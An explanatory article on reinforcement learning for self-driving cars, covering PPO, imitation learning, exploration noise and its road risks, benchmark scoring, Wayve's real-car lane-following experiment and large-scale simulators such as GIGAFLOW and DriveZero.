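# Reinforcement learning for self-driving cars: exploration risk, delayed rewards and reward shaping

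## How a driving policy learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. In a self-driving car, that program is the driving policy, usually a neural network, which maps what the car observes to an action or a planned path. Most such networks still learn first from recorded human driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach, in which developers then refine the network with reinforcement learning or other methods. Researchers developed many reinforcement learning algorithms on video games and simulated robots, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but a failed attempt in a real car can cause a crash.

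### The parts of the problem

A car on a 10 km trip might start in the left lane of a two-lane carriageway and need to leave by an exit on the right at kilometre 8, so it must change lanes before then. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the trip lasts 500 seconds. The car's software picks an action ten times a second, so it makes 5,000 decisions during the trip.

Each tenth of a second is a time step. The state is the whole situation at that time step, including the position and speed of every road user, the lanes and the signals. The observation is the part of the state that the car's cameras and other sensors detect. A motorcycle hidden behind a truck is part of the state but not the observation. Researchers who train in simulation often avoid this gap by giving the policy the simulator's own record of where everything is, called privileged input.

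An action is a steering and acceleration command or, in many recent systems, a path for the next few seconds. The policy, written π, gives every available action a probability, so the same car beside the same gap in traffic may change lanes on one run and stay in its lane on the next. Exploration means taking actions that the policy does not currently rate best. Without it, training would produce no data on what those actions lead to.

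Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and 0 at every other time step. The return is the sum of rewards over the drive. An episode is one attempt at the trip, and termination is the event that ends it, which can be arrival, a crash or a time limit. The choice of terminating events can strongly affect the return. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulators and ended the episode at any collision, so a policy that crashed lost all the reward it could still have collected.

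Most formulations also include a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every time step of delay. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write in essentially this form:

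J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first time step, T is the last time step, and E is the average over all the drives the policy might produce, given the traffic it might meet and its own random choices. The formula has no separate terms for safety, comfort or the law, so training ignores them unless the rewards include them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

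### One round of training

A return grades a whole drive, but the policy has to change action by action. Two further quantities bridge the difference. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward under the current policy. Put the car 600 m before the exit, in the left lane, with a gap open on its right. If the policy goes on to reach the destination in 80% of drives from here, the value is 0.80, leaving discounting aside. Now suppose that the drives in which it takes the gap succeed 95% of the time and the drives in which it waits succeed 70% of the time. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state, which makes +0.15 for taking the gap and −0.10 for waiting. (The figures fit together if the policy takes the gap with probability 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80.)

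In practice nobody knows these success rates, so the algorithm has to estimate them. Actor-critic methods do this with two networks: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the value. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a widely used method of this kind. A round of PPO has four stages.

The policy drives in many parallel copies of the simulator for a fixed number of time steps, often far fewer than a full episode. The program stores each state, each action and the probability that the policy gave to that action.

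A reward function, which is ordinary code that the designer writes, then scores every time step. In the example, almost all the scores are zero.

Next the program estimates advantages. For each time step it computes

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

the amount by which that step turned out better than the critic's estimate. While the car moves into the gap, the critic's estimate climbs from 0.80 to 0.95, so the δs over those steps add up to about +0.15 although no reward has arrived yet. The advantage estimate for an action also counts the δs of later steps, with fading weights:

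Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weights decay. At λ = 1 the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the discounted reward the car collected, plus the critic's estimate for everything after the last stored step, minus V(s_t). With a short recording, the result therefore depends heavily on the critic. If the critic misjudges the approach to an exit, that error carries over to the policy.

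Last comes the update. Let ρ be the new policy's probability for a stored action divided by the old policy's. The program adjusts the policy network, over several passes through the same data, to raise the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ),

where ε is typically 0.2. Without the clip this simply makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The clip removes any gain from moving further than 20% in one round: a policy that took the gap with probability 0.40 earns nothing extra for going beyond 0.48. The precaution matters. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, and averaged 0.82 with the clip at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update. One task on which training ended far below the random policy accounts for the negative figure.

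The same stage refits the critic to the new data, and an optional bonus for randomness keeps the policy exploring. The program then discards the data and drives again with the new policy. Jaeger and colleagues repeated this cycle for 300 million time steps in one simulator.

### Copying human drivers instead

Imitation learning needs no reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses recordings of human driving to train a network to predict what the driver did from what the driver saw, so no car has to try anything new. One drawback, as Yang and colleagues point out, is that the usual measure of imitation error does not distinguish a smooth path from one with hard braking if both are equally far from the human driver's path.

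The larger problem arises when the network drives. The recordings contain only states that human drivers reached. A network that steers a little wide reaches a state with little coverage in the recordings, makes more mistakes there, and drifts further. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the standard bound on the lost return. If the network departs from the expert's action with probability ε at each step of an H-step drive, and each step is worth at most 1, the loss can grow as εH², up to a constant factor and a ceiling of H. This is because the network makes εH mistakes on average, and a car that never recovers from a mistake can lose the reward from up to H steps. On the 5,000-step trip, a policy that matches the human 9,999 times in 10,000 makes half a mistake on average, and the bound allows it to lose half of the maximum return.

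That bound is a worst case, and errors on roads are usually less severe. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, drove six released end-to-end models through turns in photorealistic simulators. Most of the models steered a drifting car back on straight road, but they often failed to at junctions, and on average they passed 36% of the turns. One of the six scores 93.7 on NAVSIM, close to the human drivers' 94.6, but that benchmark grades a single four-second plan from a recorded frame. Inside junctions, another model's planned position two seconds ahead left a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached itself.

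The classic remedy, DAgger, comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy drives, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the network trains on those too. Gao and colleagues raised a lane-keeping model's pass rate on turns in one simulator from 19% to 51% by training it on driving logs, and then to 76% with DAgger. Leaving out the samples from the policy's own states lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points, depending on the simulator. A policy can therefore benefit from practice on its own mistakes without a reward, but DAgger needs an expert who can label every state the car reaches, while reinforcement learning uses a score instead.

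### Where the training happens

A policy trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from reward, which for driving means training in simulation. Jaeger and colleagues trained their policy this way. GIGAFLOW, a system in which copies of the policy drive all the cars, also trains from scratch.

Post-training starts from a network that already imitates human drivers. In Yang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning version, training maximises expected return minus a penalty for straying from the imitation-trained policy, so that the network keeps the skills it started with. *AXE* (2026), a recent example, first trains its model to imitate real driving logs, then trains it with PPO in AlpaSim, a simulator that renders camera images of reconstructed real streets. In the simulator, the policy makes two decisions a second instead of ten, to reduce rendering and to put fewer decisions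 between an action and its consequence.

Learning on a real vehicle is the rarest of the three. Rahmani and colleagues credit Kendall and colleagues with the first successful use of deep reinforcement learning on a real car, which learned to follow a lane using a single camera.

Training methods also differ in whether the car's actions change what happens next. In closed-loop training, a policy that drifts towards the lane marking gets its next observation from there and has to recover. Open-loop training uses fixed recordings, so the next frame shows the human driver's position whatever the policy proposed. Much current work described as reinforcement learning is open-loop, although Rahmani and colleagues call reinforcement learning inherently closed-loop. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), most post-training of end-to-end models uses logged states, and methods such as AutoVLA's turn a score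 for a proposed path into the reward. AutoVLA was one of the six models in the turning tests and passed between 13% and 42% of the turns, depending on the simulator. Much of the preference for logs is due to the computation that closed-loop training requires. *OPTED* (2026) treats exploration with rendered camera images as computationally infeasible and confines it to a simulator that renders nothing.

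### The benchmarks and their scores

CARLA is a simulator with computer-game graphics and scripted hazards. Its driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the penalty as 1/(1 + Σcⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of offences of type j and cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. A car that completes the full 10 km but hits one vehicle scores 100/1.7, or about 59, while a car that commits no offences but misses the exit at kilometre 8 scores about 80. The CARLA team introduced this formula in March 2025 because entrants had learned to raise their scores under version 2.0 by stopping early. The team advises against comparing scores across the two versions, and the CARLA results in *CaRL* use the older formula.

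nuPlan draws on 1,300 hours of real urban driving, by the count in *CarPLAN* (2026), and runs 15-second simulations. The closed-loop score, from 0 to 100, averages progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, and falls to zero for violations such as a collision. As *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) explains, the other road users replay their recorded paths in the non-reactive version, whereas in the reactive version other vehicles follow a simple car-following rule.

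*Waymax* (2023) introduced a similar simulator, built for fast parallel computing, with scenes from more than 250 hours of driving data released by the robotaxi company Waymo. Researchers usually report separate rates from it, such as the share of drives with a collision and the share in which the car leaves the road.

NAVSIM asks for one plan from one recorded moment, follows it for four seconds, and lets nothing in the scene react. The PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model, is defined in *NAVSIM* (2024) as

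PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

The collision term (NC) drops to zero if the car is at fault in a collision with another road user, and the drivable-area term (DAC) drops to zero if the car leaves the drivable area. The other terms score progress, time to collision and comfort. On the benchmark's selected hard scenes, human drivers score 95% and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 22%. Yang and colleagues class the test as open-loop and find that published scores are now too close together to distinguish between methods. At 20 metres per second, a four-second plan covers 80 m, so a lane change 600 m before an exit is scored long before anyone could know whether the car made the exit.

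### Where the loop is weak

To learn that the car should take this gap 600 m before that exit, the policy has to take it sometimes during training. It will also sometimes take a gap that is too small. A simulator resets after a bad attempt, but on a motorway, trying an action to gather data can injure the people in the other car.

The reward for a good lane change comes when the car reaches its destination, 130 seconds and 1,300 decisions later. Knox and colleagues observe that much of what makes a drive good or bad lies at its end, which makes it hard to work out which earlier decisions deserve credit and tempting to add rewards along the way. A designer might add a small reward for moving right early. This is reward shaping, and it means the policy is rewarded for changing lanes even if the car never arrives.

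Rewards are also harder to measure on the road than in simulation. A simulator's reward function can use the exact position of every vehicle, but a real car has to rely on its sensors. If they miss a motorcycle behind a truck, the policy can cut off the motorcycle and still receive the full reward.

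## Exploration: trying untested actions in a real car

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) call exploration inherently unsafe, because unfamiliar behaviour can end in a collision, but indispensable, because without it the policy converges on poor driving. The danger depends partly on how the algorithm generates untested actions.

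### Sampling, entropy and added noise

PPO explores by sampling. For steering, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the program draws the action from the bell curve that they define:

a_t = m_t + s_t ε_t

Here ε_t is a random number from the standard normal distribution. If the mean is 1° to the left and the standard deviation is 2°, the car steers right on about 31% of such time steps. When the policy instead chooses from a short list of actions, some algorithms use epsilon-greedy exploration, which picks an action at random with a small fixed probability. *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a variant that picks higher-rated actions more often.

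Sampling tends to fade as training goes on, because each update shifts probability towards the actions that have done well so far. An entropy bonus slows this down. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a list of actions it equals

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

A policy that takes a gap in traffic with probability 0.4 and waits with probability 0.6 has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two actions. If it takes the gap only 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.06. The algorithm adds a small multiple of the entropy as a bonus to the quantity it maximises, which slightly penalises certainty. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) notes that maximising entropy amounts to pulling the policy towards a uniform distribution. In a uniform distribution, full left lock is as likely as straight ahead,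 so the bonus favours variety whether or not the actions make sense on a road.

Some algorithms train a policy that outputs a single action with no randomness, and the program has to add noise to it. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, introduced the best known of these, DDPG. They took the noise from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists use to model the velocity of a particle slowed by friction:

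x_{t+1} = x_t + θ(μ − x_t) + σε_t

The program adds x_t to the action at step t. The designer sets μ, the level to which the noise returns (normally zero); θ, the strength of the pull back to μ; and σ, the size of the new random term at each step. When μ is zero, each value is 1 − θ times the last one plus a new random term, so values k steps apart have a correlation of (1 − θ)^k. Lillicrap and colleagues used θ = 0.15 and σ = 0.2. Consecutive values then have a correlation of 0.85, and at ten steps a second a push to the left usually lasts several tenths of a second.

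Correlated noise takes the car further than independent noise because the car's position depends on the accumulated effect of its steering. Independent pushes to the left and right mostly cancel, so over n steps their sum has a standard deviation of √n times that of a single push. With Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise of the same size per step, the standard deviation of the sum is larger by a factor approaching √((2 − θ)/θ), which is about 3.5 at θ = 0.15. Inertia adds to the difference. *Learning Control for Air Hockey Striking using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares a physical system with inertia to a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and damps fast ones. Correlated steering noise makes the car wander to the edges of its lane, while independent noise makes it shake in the middle and yields little data about the edges.

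Strongly correlated noise can work less well than mildly correlated noise. Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2023), in *Colored Noise in PPO*, tried several strengths of correlation on 16 simulated tasks and found that mild correlation worked best on average. It roughly matched the best setting for the task on 11 of them, while independent noise did so on 8. López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, compared seven kinds of noise on 12 simulated tasks, and the most strongly correlated kinds, including Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, performed worst. When noise alone moved a point around a square, independent noise kept it near the centre and strongly correlated noise left it stuck at the edges. Neither group tested road driving, where similar behaviour could take a car to the kerb or into the oncoming lane.

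### What a small error does at speed

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with its heading off by 2° moves sideways by 15 × sin 2°, or 0.52 m, each second. If the car is 1.8 m wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it has 0.85 m to spare on each side and reaches the lane marking after 1.6 seconds. At 4° it takes 0.8 seconds. In that time, a safety driver must notice the drift, decide whether it is a random push about to fade or a real mistake, and turn the wheel. Correlated noise is informative because its pushes persist, but a persistent push can also carry the car out of its lane before the driver corrects it.

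Collision counts from simulated training give an idea of the risk. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies in the MetaDrive simulator and counted collisions with traffic or obstacles. PPO had about 45 collisions per thousand time steps over a million steps. SAC and DSAC, two algorithms whose objective includes an entropy bonus, had between 7 and 8 per thousand. Li and colleagues' own method, which had a person at a steering wheel ready to take over, lowered the rate to 0.6 per thousand, but that still meant 32 collisions in 50,000 steps.

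### Wayve's experiment in 2018

The British company Wayve tried this kind of exploration on a real car. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used DDPG to teach a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric car, to follow a lane. They started with random network weights and trained the car on 250 m of private road, with all computation on board.

The policy received the image from one forward-facing camera on the roof, the car's speed and its steering angle. It had no map and no measurement of its position in the lane. It output a steering position and a target speed. In one version, the network processed the raw image. In the other, a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images into a short list of numbers) processed the image first.

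The reward at each time step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. Adding up speed over time gives distance, so the policy was in effect learning to drive as far as possible before a takeover.

Wayve's team first tuned the noise in a simulator, where θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4 worked best, and then adjusted it until the real car behaved much as the simulated one had. At θ = 0.6, a random push almost vanishes after three steps. Kendall and colleagues describe the choice of noise as a direct trade-off with the comfort of the safety driver, who has to catch the car's mistakes. Larger noise covers more states and actions, but small noise that returns quickly to zero is easier for the driver to anticipate. The usual advice on exploration doesn't account for the driver, because it considers only how fast the policy learns.

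The safety driver controlled the session with four commands. "Train" let the car drive with noise added to its actions and then updated the networks. "Test" ran the policy without noise or updates. "Undo" discarded an episode that had ended for a reason other than bad driving and restored the networks to their earlier state. "Done" ended the session. After each training episode, the driver took about 10 seconds to steer the car back to the centre of the lane, while the computer took about 25 seconds to update the networks.

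| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per takeover in test | Takeovers in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 22.7 | 11 |
| Trained on raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | – | 0 |

These are the best results for each policy. The version with compressed images learned to drive the whole road after covering less than the road's length in training, in episodes averaging 18 m. The road was not trivial for the two untrained policies, and driving straight ahead needed 11 takeovers.

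The road was still an easy place to explore. An episode ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, and at that speed a 2° error moves the car only 10 cm sideways in a second. The car was trained and tested on the same 250 m, which offered no choice of route. The policy also learned nothing about traffic. Kendall and colleagues report that the common reason for using "undo" was that other drivers wanted to use the road, so the procedure deleted the episodes in which the car met other drivers.

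Wayve hoped to go much further than lane following. In a passage that the law firm Osborne Clarke reprinted in *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*, Wayve imagined a fleet that starts at 95% of the quality of a human driver and reaches 99% after a month of learning from takeovers. The figures were illustrative, and nothing in the lane-following result supports them. In follow-up work, which Packt Hub covered, Wayve moved the trial and error from the car to a prediction model learned from driving data.

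### When exploration is too weak

A policy is in a local optimum when every small change makes it worse, although a very different policy would do much better. Suppose that the reward is 1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If an untrained policy crashes on 95% of the trips it starts, its average reward for setting off is −0.9, so training makes the car less likely to set off. A good policy might arrive 99% of the time and average 0.98, but driving only beats parking once more than half the trips succeed. If the car stops setting off, it no longer collects the driving data it needs to learn that better policy.

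Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in CARLA using PPO with a bell-curve action distribution and an entropy bonus, but it got stuck at a point where staying still earned the most reward. To fix this, they added a training term that depends on how the episode ended and applies to its last 100 steps, or ten seconds. If the car collided or ran a red light, the term shifts the acceleration distribution towards braking. If the car was blocked, the term shifts that distribution towards accelerating, and if the car left its route, the term spreads out the steering distribution.

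With this term, training succeeded, but it was slow and varied widely between runs. Replacing the bell curve with a beta distribution, which stays within the limits of the steering and pedals, helped substantially, but some runs still collapsed without the term. With the beta distribution, the best policy trained with the term and the best trained without it each completed 72% of the test routes without a collision or blockage, so the term mainly made training more reliable. The term also relies on an assumption about driving that can be wrong. If a car stops across a junction and gets hit, it needed to move, but the term would push it to slow down.

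Kendall and colleagues warned that a policy trained with their reward might also avoid hard manoeuvres such as right turns in the UK, where the car has to cross oncoming traffic. Part of the problem is that the function rewards distance in any direction, which more exploration would not correct. They suggested making the reward depend on a navigation command. Even then, if the first attempts at the turn mostly fail, the policy can learn to wait at the junction before it has ever made the turn well.

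Results can also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Lillicrap and colleagues trained DDPG five times on the racing simulator TORCS, using the car's measured state as input. The best run scored 1,840, but the average was −393. Some runs learned to complete a circuit, while others never learned a sensible policy. Unstable value estimates may explain some of the spread, along with poor exploration, but whatever the cause, a team training on a real car would have to deal with the failed runs too.

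Starting from a network that already imitates human drivers avoids most of the early crashes, but it can also leave too little variety in the paths the model generates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, found that imitation training tends to collapse exploration in driving models, so later reinforcement learning stops improving early. If the model generates nearly the same path every time, the paths earn nearly the same score and the advantages are close to zero. They changed the training to produce more varied paths. Their model scored 90.3 on NAVSIM with one plan per scene and 94.8 when they counted the best of several, so it was already generating better plans than the one it would normally drive.

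### What random noise rarely finds

Adding random noise to a policy's actions is a poor way to discover a manoeuvre, even when there is plenty of noise. Suppose that a lane change needs two seconds of steering to the right, and that the policy's average action is to steer straight ahead. At ten decisions a second, 20 random pushes in a row must point right. If the pushes are independent, the probability of this is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If neighbouring pushes have a correlation of 0.85, it rises to a few per cent. But to overtake a slow truck, the car must also pull out when there is a gap, accelerate, hold the other lane and return at the right moment. These steps might take another ten seconds, and the same noise that helped start the lane change can ruin them.

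One way to make exploration more coherent is to make fewer, longer decisions. In *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, each action lasts for several simulator frames, although holding it for too long can rule out the correct response. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving using Task-Agnostic and Ego-Centric Motion Skills* (2022), the policy picks from a learned library of multi-step motions and explores by trying different ones. Even a random choice then produces coherent driving, but the policy cannot discover a manoeuvre that the library cannot produce.

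Rare encounters are even harder to explore, because exploration varies only the car's own actions. Adding noise to the steering, for example, will not make a child run out from behind a parked van. If such an encounter happens once in 100,000 km and the policy tries a useful alternative response one time in a hundred, the car would have to drive 10 million km on average to try it once. Most of the other untested responses it tried in that distance would be bad. Crashes this rare also make the training updates noisy, which is a credit assignment problem.

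### Later experiments on real vehicles

Li and colleagues trained a vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, again starting with an untrained policy. They don't give the vehicle's dimensions, so it may not be a full-size car. The policy sampled its own actions, with an automatically adjusted entropy bonus, and a human could override it at any time. The algorithm learned from these overrides instead of from a reward.

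For the first 10,000 steps, the driving was highly random and the human took over often. By 40,000 steps, the vehicle could drive straight, although its speed oscillated. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the team introduced harder situations with pedestrians and traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route alone. Li and colleagues say the full run of 100,000 steps took about two hours, but at ten steps per second it would take 2.8 hours. The vehicle then drove a second campus route, past a stationary vehicle and through a busy junction. The campus is a much harder setting than Wayve's private road, but a few completed routes are not enough to estimate how often the policy would crash. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports training on the same campus for the same number of steps, also under supervision.

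*Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) allowed less freedom. Its policy first learned from 24 human demonstrations of driving a ground vehicle round an obstacle, 12 on each side. It then continued to learn on the vehicle in two layouts, one that blocked a side used in the demonstrations and one that required a figure of eight. The policy could propose short paths that were untested, but the vehicle followed a path only after a safety check had certified it.

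Researchers have let small cars explore far more freely. In *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023), a radio-controlled car trained by itself, hitting things and recovering, and learned to drive a range of courses in under 20 minutes of practice. In *ReBound* (2026), a one-tenth-scale car learned to drive fast without anyone resetting it after a collision. People only placed it on the course and changed its batteries. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) reports that after 15 minutes of further training on a real track, all three of its continually trained policies lapped faster than a conventional controller. These experiments show that learning on a vehicle can be quick when crashes do little harm, so they are weak evidence for a car carrying people.

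Other projects explored in simulation and then put the trained policy on a large vehicle. *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving* (2019) used a physical car. In *Toward Real-World Autonomous Off-Road Driving with Reinforcement Learning*, Song (2026) used a full-scale off-road vehicle, which ran the policy without further training. Two reasons to explore in simulation are safety and the amount of practice required. Jaeger and colleagues used 300 million time steps in one simulator, which would take a real car 347 days of nonstop driving at ten decisions a second.

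## Training in simulation and fixing the policy before deployment

Few projects let a driving policy explore in a real car, and there is an argument for keeping it that way. It has four premises:

1. An exploratory action is more likely to cause a crash than the action the policy rates best.
2. Other road users bear part of that risk, and nobody has asked them.
3. Simulation can supply most of the experience that exploration on the road would provide.
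4. A policy that keeps changing after release is no longer the policy that its developers tested.

If all four hold, developers should explore only in simulation, then stop training, test the policy and release it unchanged. They can still train a better version later, as long as they test that one too.

### Crash risk and consent

Exploration adds little risk when a policy is untrained, because its best-rated action is hardly better than a random one. It adds much more once a car is good enough for public roads, because the best-rated action is then nearly always safe.

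Even rare exploration can noticeably raise a car's crash rate. Suppose a car averages 15 metres per second and makes ten decisions a second, of which one in a thousand is exploratory. Over a million kilometres it takes about 670,000 exploratory actions. If one in a million of them causes a crash, exploration adds 0.67 crashes. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. That is 1.2 per million kilometres, so a car that otherwise matched those drivers would crash about 55% more often.

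A few extra crashes now might prevent many more later, if the car discovers a safer way to drive and the developer passes it on to a whole fleet. This would justify exploring on real roads only if the developer couldn't have made the same discovery in simulation.

A passenger can agree to ride in a car that experiments, but the cyclist beside it has no say. Learner drivers also put cyclists at extra risk, and most people accept this because a person has no other way to become a driver and an instructor usually sits in the next seat. If a policy can learn most of the same things in a simulator, its developer can't justify the risk in the same way. Consent hardly matters on a closed test track, because the public isn't exposed to the risk.

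### How GIGAFLOW trains a policy

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy in GIGAFLOW, a simulator that ran 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 vehicles. In under ten days, on one computer with eight GPUs, the simulated road users drove 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, at a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres. The simulator is this fast because it renders no images. It moves boxes over a map and gives the policy the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby boxes directly.

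The policy needed much of that practice. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million state transitions (one transition is one time step for one road user), the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, vehicles in the farthest lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion every vehicle merged reliably. The early part of this training would be too dangerous to carry out on a real motorway.

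One network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Each road user has its own destination, observes the scene from its own position and receives its own reward. The traffic therefore becomes more competent as the policy improves. The danger is that the policy only learns to drive among exact copies of itself, and GIGAFLOW reduces this danger by giving the copies different rewards. Each road user's reward is a weighted sum,

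r_t = Σ_k α_k r_{k,t},

whose terms cover reaching the destination, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, red lights and a few other things. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws the weights α_k at random for each road user and feeds them to the network as an input. A driver with a low weight on red lights is more likely to run them, and a rare few drive against the traffic. No driver observes anyone else's weights, so the policy must handle junctions without knowing whether the approaching car will stop. After training, the developers can choose a cautious set of weights without retraining the network.

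The simulator also adds random errors to the vehicles' states and movements. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Training leaves out the data from these drivers, so the policy practises avoiding them without being trained on their mistakes. Red lights never last longer than ten seconds, because discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after a long wait, which could teach the policy to run the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the trained policy still waits at the longer lights in benchmarks.

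Most of the simulated driving is uneventful. When a car follows an empty lane, the critic predicts the return accurately, the advantage is close to zero, and the time step barely changes the network. GIGAFLOW therefore discards every time step for which

|Â_t| < 0.01 Ā_max,

where Ā_max is a moving average of the largest advantage in recent rounds. If that average is 5, any time step with an advantage between −0.05 and 0.05 goes. This advantage filtering removes about 80% of the data on average and over 90% early in training. It raised the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second, and the team's experiments suggest that it also makes the policy more robust.

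### How to read GIGAFLOW's collision counts

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on benchmarks whose data it had not been trained on. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The team watched all 15 and judged nine unavoidable, because of sensor noise or because another road user appeared inside the car's outline. In four others, a pedestrian following a recorded path walked into the car while the car was stopped or trying to avoid the pedestrian. In the remaining two, another vehicle ran a red light.

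On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or 0.4%. The team attributed 104 to the benchmark's simulated traffic, which sometimes swerved into the car, and 78 to scenarios that began with a collision under way. They judged the other five avoidable and caused by the policy.

The developers made these judgements themselves, although they published the videos. If the benchmark's traffic behaves oddly enough to cause most of the collisions, avoiding collisions with it is also weaker evidence of how the policy would handle real traffic.

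The best-known result is that the policy drove over 3 million km between incidents inside GIGAFLOW, more than three times the distance between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The test had less noise and more frequent decisions than training, and all the traffic consisted of copies of the same policy with reward weights that put safety first. The 3 million km took 17.5 years of simulated driving, an average of about 20 km/h. The result shows that the policy is very reliable in slow, familiar traffic, but it should not be compared with human crash rates.

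### The systems that followed in 2026

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, criticise GIGAFLOW's training world as too narrow because it uses variants of a few synthetic maps and its only static obstacles are immobile vehicles. Their system, from the company Applied Intuition, fills real road layouts with scripted hazards, such as rows of traffic cones, groups of crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. The other traffic includes both copies of the policy and vehicles that follow hand-written rules, which keeps the policy from relying on every driver to behave as it would.

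A real car has cameras instead of a list of exact positions, so *DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, splits the training in two. The first policy, DriveRL, receives the exact state of the scene and trains from scratch with PPO in scenes based on nuPlan recordings, which took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. A second network then sees only the camera images from recorded scenes and learns to copy the path that DriveRL would take in each. The camera network never explores, and reinforcement learning requires no image rendering.

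A small version of the camera network scored 93.9 on NAVSIM when trained on human paths and 93.6 when trained on DriveRL's. The score rose to 94.4 when the team also had DriveRL drive to destinations that the human driver hadn't chosen. This gave the network several correct paths to learn from in each recorded scene, instead of only the one the driver took.

Another 2026 system, GigaPixel, trains its camera policy in the simulator. According to *DriveZero*, GigaPixel renders a simplified world and uses DAgger in self-play, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning as the expert. The camera policy therefore gets corrections in states it reached itself, unlike Xiaomi's. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark built from reconstructed real scenes, GigaPixel scored 38.5, while DriveZero scored 39.4, or 46.6 after training on additional simulated scenes.

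| Planner | Roads used in training | Other road users in training | nuPlan score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Variants of eight synthetic maps | Copies of the policy | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Real nuPlan maps | Copies of the policy and scripted road users | 94.2 |
| DriveRL | Real nuPlan scenes | Recorded and rule-driven road users | 94.3 |
| PDM-Closed | No training | No training | 92.1 |

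The scores are too close to rank the three learned policies. PDM-Closed, a planner built on hand-written rules, scores only about two points lower. Of the three, GIGAFLOW's result is arguably the most impressive, because the other two trained on maps from the benchmark's cities.

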